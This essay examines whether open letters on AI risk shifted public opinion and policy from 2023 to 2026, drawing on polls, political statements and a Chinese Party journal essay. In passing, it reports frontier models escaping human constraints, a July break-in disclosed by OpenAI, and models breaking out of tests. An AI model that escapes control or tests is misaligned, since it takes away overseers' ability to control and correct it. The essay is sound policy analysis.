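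In May 2023 The Elders asked for an international AI safety body, and Mary Robinson, one of their members, repeated the request after the 2024 Seoul summit. An earlier call by The Elders said AI "poses an existential threat to humanity" and proposed institutions modelled on those that control nuclear weapons. The 2026 declaration concentrates on weapons, surveillance, misinformation and data centres' use of water and electricity, and argues that AI safety "must be broadened". It mentions neither extinction nor a new body. The Elders were moving away from talk of extinction while some governments were becoming more willing to discuss it.

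### Scientists' warnings about the environment

Environmental scientists have been repeating their warnings for much longer. In November 1992, about 1,700 scientists, including most living Nobel laureates in the sciences, signed the *World Scientists' Warning to Humanity*. The ecologist William Ripple and his colleagues published a second notice in 2017 with more than 15,000 signers. In 2019, about 11,000 scientists signed a warning of a climate emergency.

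Ripple and his colleagues found that since 1992 the ozone layer had stabilised, but most of the other problems they examined had got worse. Governments had agreed in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, five years before the first warning, so even that success was not a result of the warning.

The number of signers grew about ninefold while the problems mostly deepened. Things might have gone worse without the warnings, but a series of letters can evidently keep attracting signers for decades without getting governments to do enough. The growing totals for AI letters are therefore not very reassuring. AI campaigners also have less reason to expect a slow build-up of pressure to work, since many of them think the dangerous period is only years away.

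### What politicians can now say

In March 2023, people at a White House briefing laughed when a reporter quoted a prediction that AI would kill everyone. The reporter went on, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" The press secretary did not give an opinion, according to the White House transcript. The next question was whether President Biden worried that AI might become self-aware.

Three years later, YouGov (2026) put nearly the same prediction to the public as an ordinary survey question. Around the start of June, it asked Americans whether they agreed with Yudkowsky that if anybody builds superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. About 50% disagreed and 22% agreed, so a politician who repeated the prediction would be expressing a view that a sizable minority shares.

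The Overton window has widened for policies as well as fears. In 2023 no American official took up the pause letter's request for a moratorium. In September 2026 Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, said "We need to pump the brakes until we have rules in place", as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported. By December there was a draft bill, with a Republican backer, that would have let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. In Britain, an MP introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and the government rejected it as the wrong approach but did not ridicule it.

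Donald Trump's statements show how uneven the change has been. In September he described efforts to limit AI as part of a conspiracy. On 20 November, a day after telling foreign leaders that he opposed robust regulation, he said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). The debate has widened more than it has shifted, because politicians can now call for a slowdown without being laughed at but can still mock the idea with few consequences.

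### What repeated polls show

YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 American adults in November 2023 how concerned they were that AI might wipe out humanity, and about 43% were very or somewhat concerned. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that the share was 36% a year later. YouGov found that it rose again after March 2025.

Gallup (2026) recorded a similar dip when it asked whether AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac University asked about harm and good in people's "day-to-day lives", but its polls cover only the later rise. Its 2025 and March 2026 results are in HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*, and its latest are in its own *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

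| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 43% | 36% | rose after March | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University) | – | – | 44% | 55% (March), 53% (September) |

Campaigners published letters throughout this period, including many in 2024, while concern first fell and then rose. The letters alone can't explain both changes. Fatigue might explain the fall, but then concern should have kept falling.

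Worry about jobs plausibly explains the later rise. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University (2026). Hardly any of the letters were mainly about jobs.

The summer of 2026 was also a good test of whether dramatic events change these answers. Between Quinnipiac's March and September polls, OpenAI disclosed the break-in, more than a thousand AI workers signed their letter, and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. The share of respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life barely changed. That question may be a poor measure of concern about catastrophic risk, since someone can fear a rogue AI system and still find a chatbot useful.

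### Seventy-three per cent or six per cent

Quinnipiac's September poll also found that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival". There is no earlier result to compare with this total of 73%, and the wording makes concern easy to express because "potentially" covers even a remote possibility.

Other questions about extinction produce much lower numbers. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in early June, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The 27% is lower partly because the poll came before the break-in, but people can also be concerned about something they think unlikely.

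Even the YouGov question that looks useful for tracking change is ambiguous. A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that it doesn't make clear whether people should consider how likely they think the outcome is. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without specifying AI, 41% were concerned (*Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*). So some of the worry that people report about AI may be a more general unease.

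The results on pace are more consistent. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adates from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of respondents described the speed of AI development as "too fast", 27% as "about right" and 8% as "too slow". When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Another September poll, in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also found a preference for slowing over stopping.

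This is closer to the July letter by AI company employees than to the 2025 call for a prohibition. It is also good news for politicians who want independent testing, because 86% of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. But 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. A government could respond to the larger group by policing misuse without addressing the problem of controlling AI itself.

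### Worry has become more partisan

In 2023, similar shares of American liberals (42%) and conservatives (45%) were concerned about AI causing human extinction, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was essentially unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

Other polls from that month show a similar gap. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. In April 2023, Elsey and Moss had found no clear difference between the parties on a pause.

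The letters probably did not cause this split. Organisers had worked hard to recruit conservatives, and Bannon signed more than one of the texts. A likelier cause is that Trump became the most prominent defender of fast AI development, and voters often take their cues from their party's leader. But the split limits what the letters achieved, because bipartisan lists of signers were supposed to keep the subject from becoming partisan, and worry about AI has become more partisan.

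Opinion on policy has divided less along party lines. About eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, told AP-NORC that the government should make keeping AI under human control a high priority. A Republican senator can therefore still support testing, as long as it does not sound like a plan to hold back American companies.

### A warning in the Communist Party's journal

The most surprising change in official language took place in China. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that humans don't expect and might even threaten human survival. The essay appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan,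 who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

Readers can easily read too much into this one sentence. It comes at the end of a paragraph about deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and military AI. Some readers take the Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. The essay gives more space to the gap between rich and poor countries, and to export controls that it says damage trust. It calls for firm safety limits and lasting human control over AI, but not for a slowdown. It suggests that countries begin by cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief. Some observers think the essay may express only the journal's own view. But the journal's website repeated the passage eleven days later, in Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026),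 so the wording was probably not a mistake.

The essay cites Xi's July speech at the World AI Conference but no open letter. One of the four proposals in that speech was to strengthen awareness of risk and keep AI safe and controllable. The essay's line about models already escaping control sounds like a reference to incidents such as the July break-in. Warnings from Anthropic researchers had drawn attention in China in September, but policymakers there had already been preparing for some of the same risks, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported.

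If letters had any influence in Beijing, it may have come earlier and through Chinese scientists. On 9 January the *People's Daily* published Peng and Zeng's (2026) *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to super AI"). The second author, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed The Elders' declaration eleven weeks later. In February China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) went further than the *Qiushi* essay, arguing that it was better "to slow down a bit" than to risk an irreversible situation. Both articles came out within four months of the 2025 superintelligence statement, which is consistent with influence. But Zeng did not need a foreign campaign to give him the idea, and an official newspaper has other reasons to criticise a race that American companies are leading.

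### Which changes came before the letters?

The Trump administration was reconsidering government review of new models weeks before its conservative allies wrote to it in May 2026, so their letter cannot have started the change. Tina Nguyen of The Verge, quoted in The Week's *AI*, attributed the reversal to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, new rules in other countries, and David Sacks's departure as AI czar.

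The letters are more likely to have contributed to the change in 2023, when Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in speeches. But ChatGPT and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google had already raised alarm about AI.

By 2026, many more things besides letters could have changed public opinion. Models had become far more capable, some had broken out of tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares had published a book making the most extreme version of the argument. That September, Quinnipiac cited "recent warnings about rogue AI agents" and the race with China when explaining why it was asking about human survival. The letter from AI company employees had come out two months earlier, as part of the same wave of news, so no September poll can isolate its effect.

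Pollsters could measure a letter's effect on public opinion fairly cheaply by telling a randomly chosen half of their respondents about the letter and its signers, telling the other half nothing, and then asking everyone the same policy question. Repeating this with each new letter would show whether later letters had less effect.
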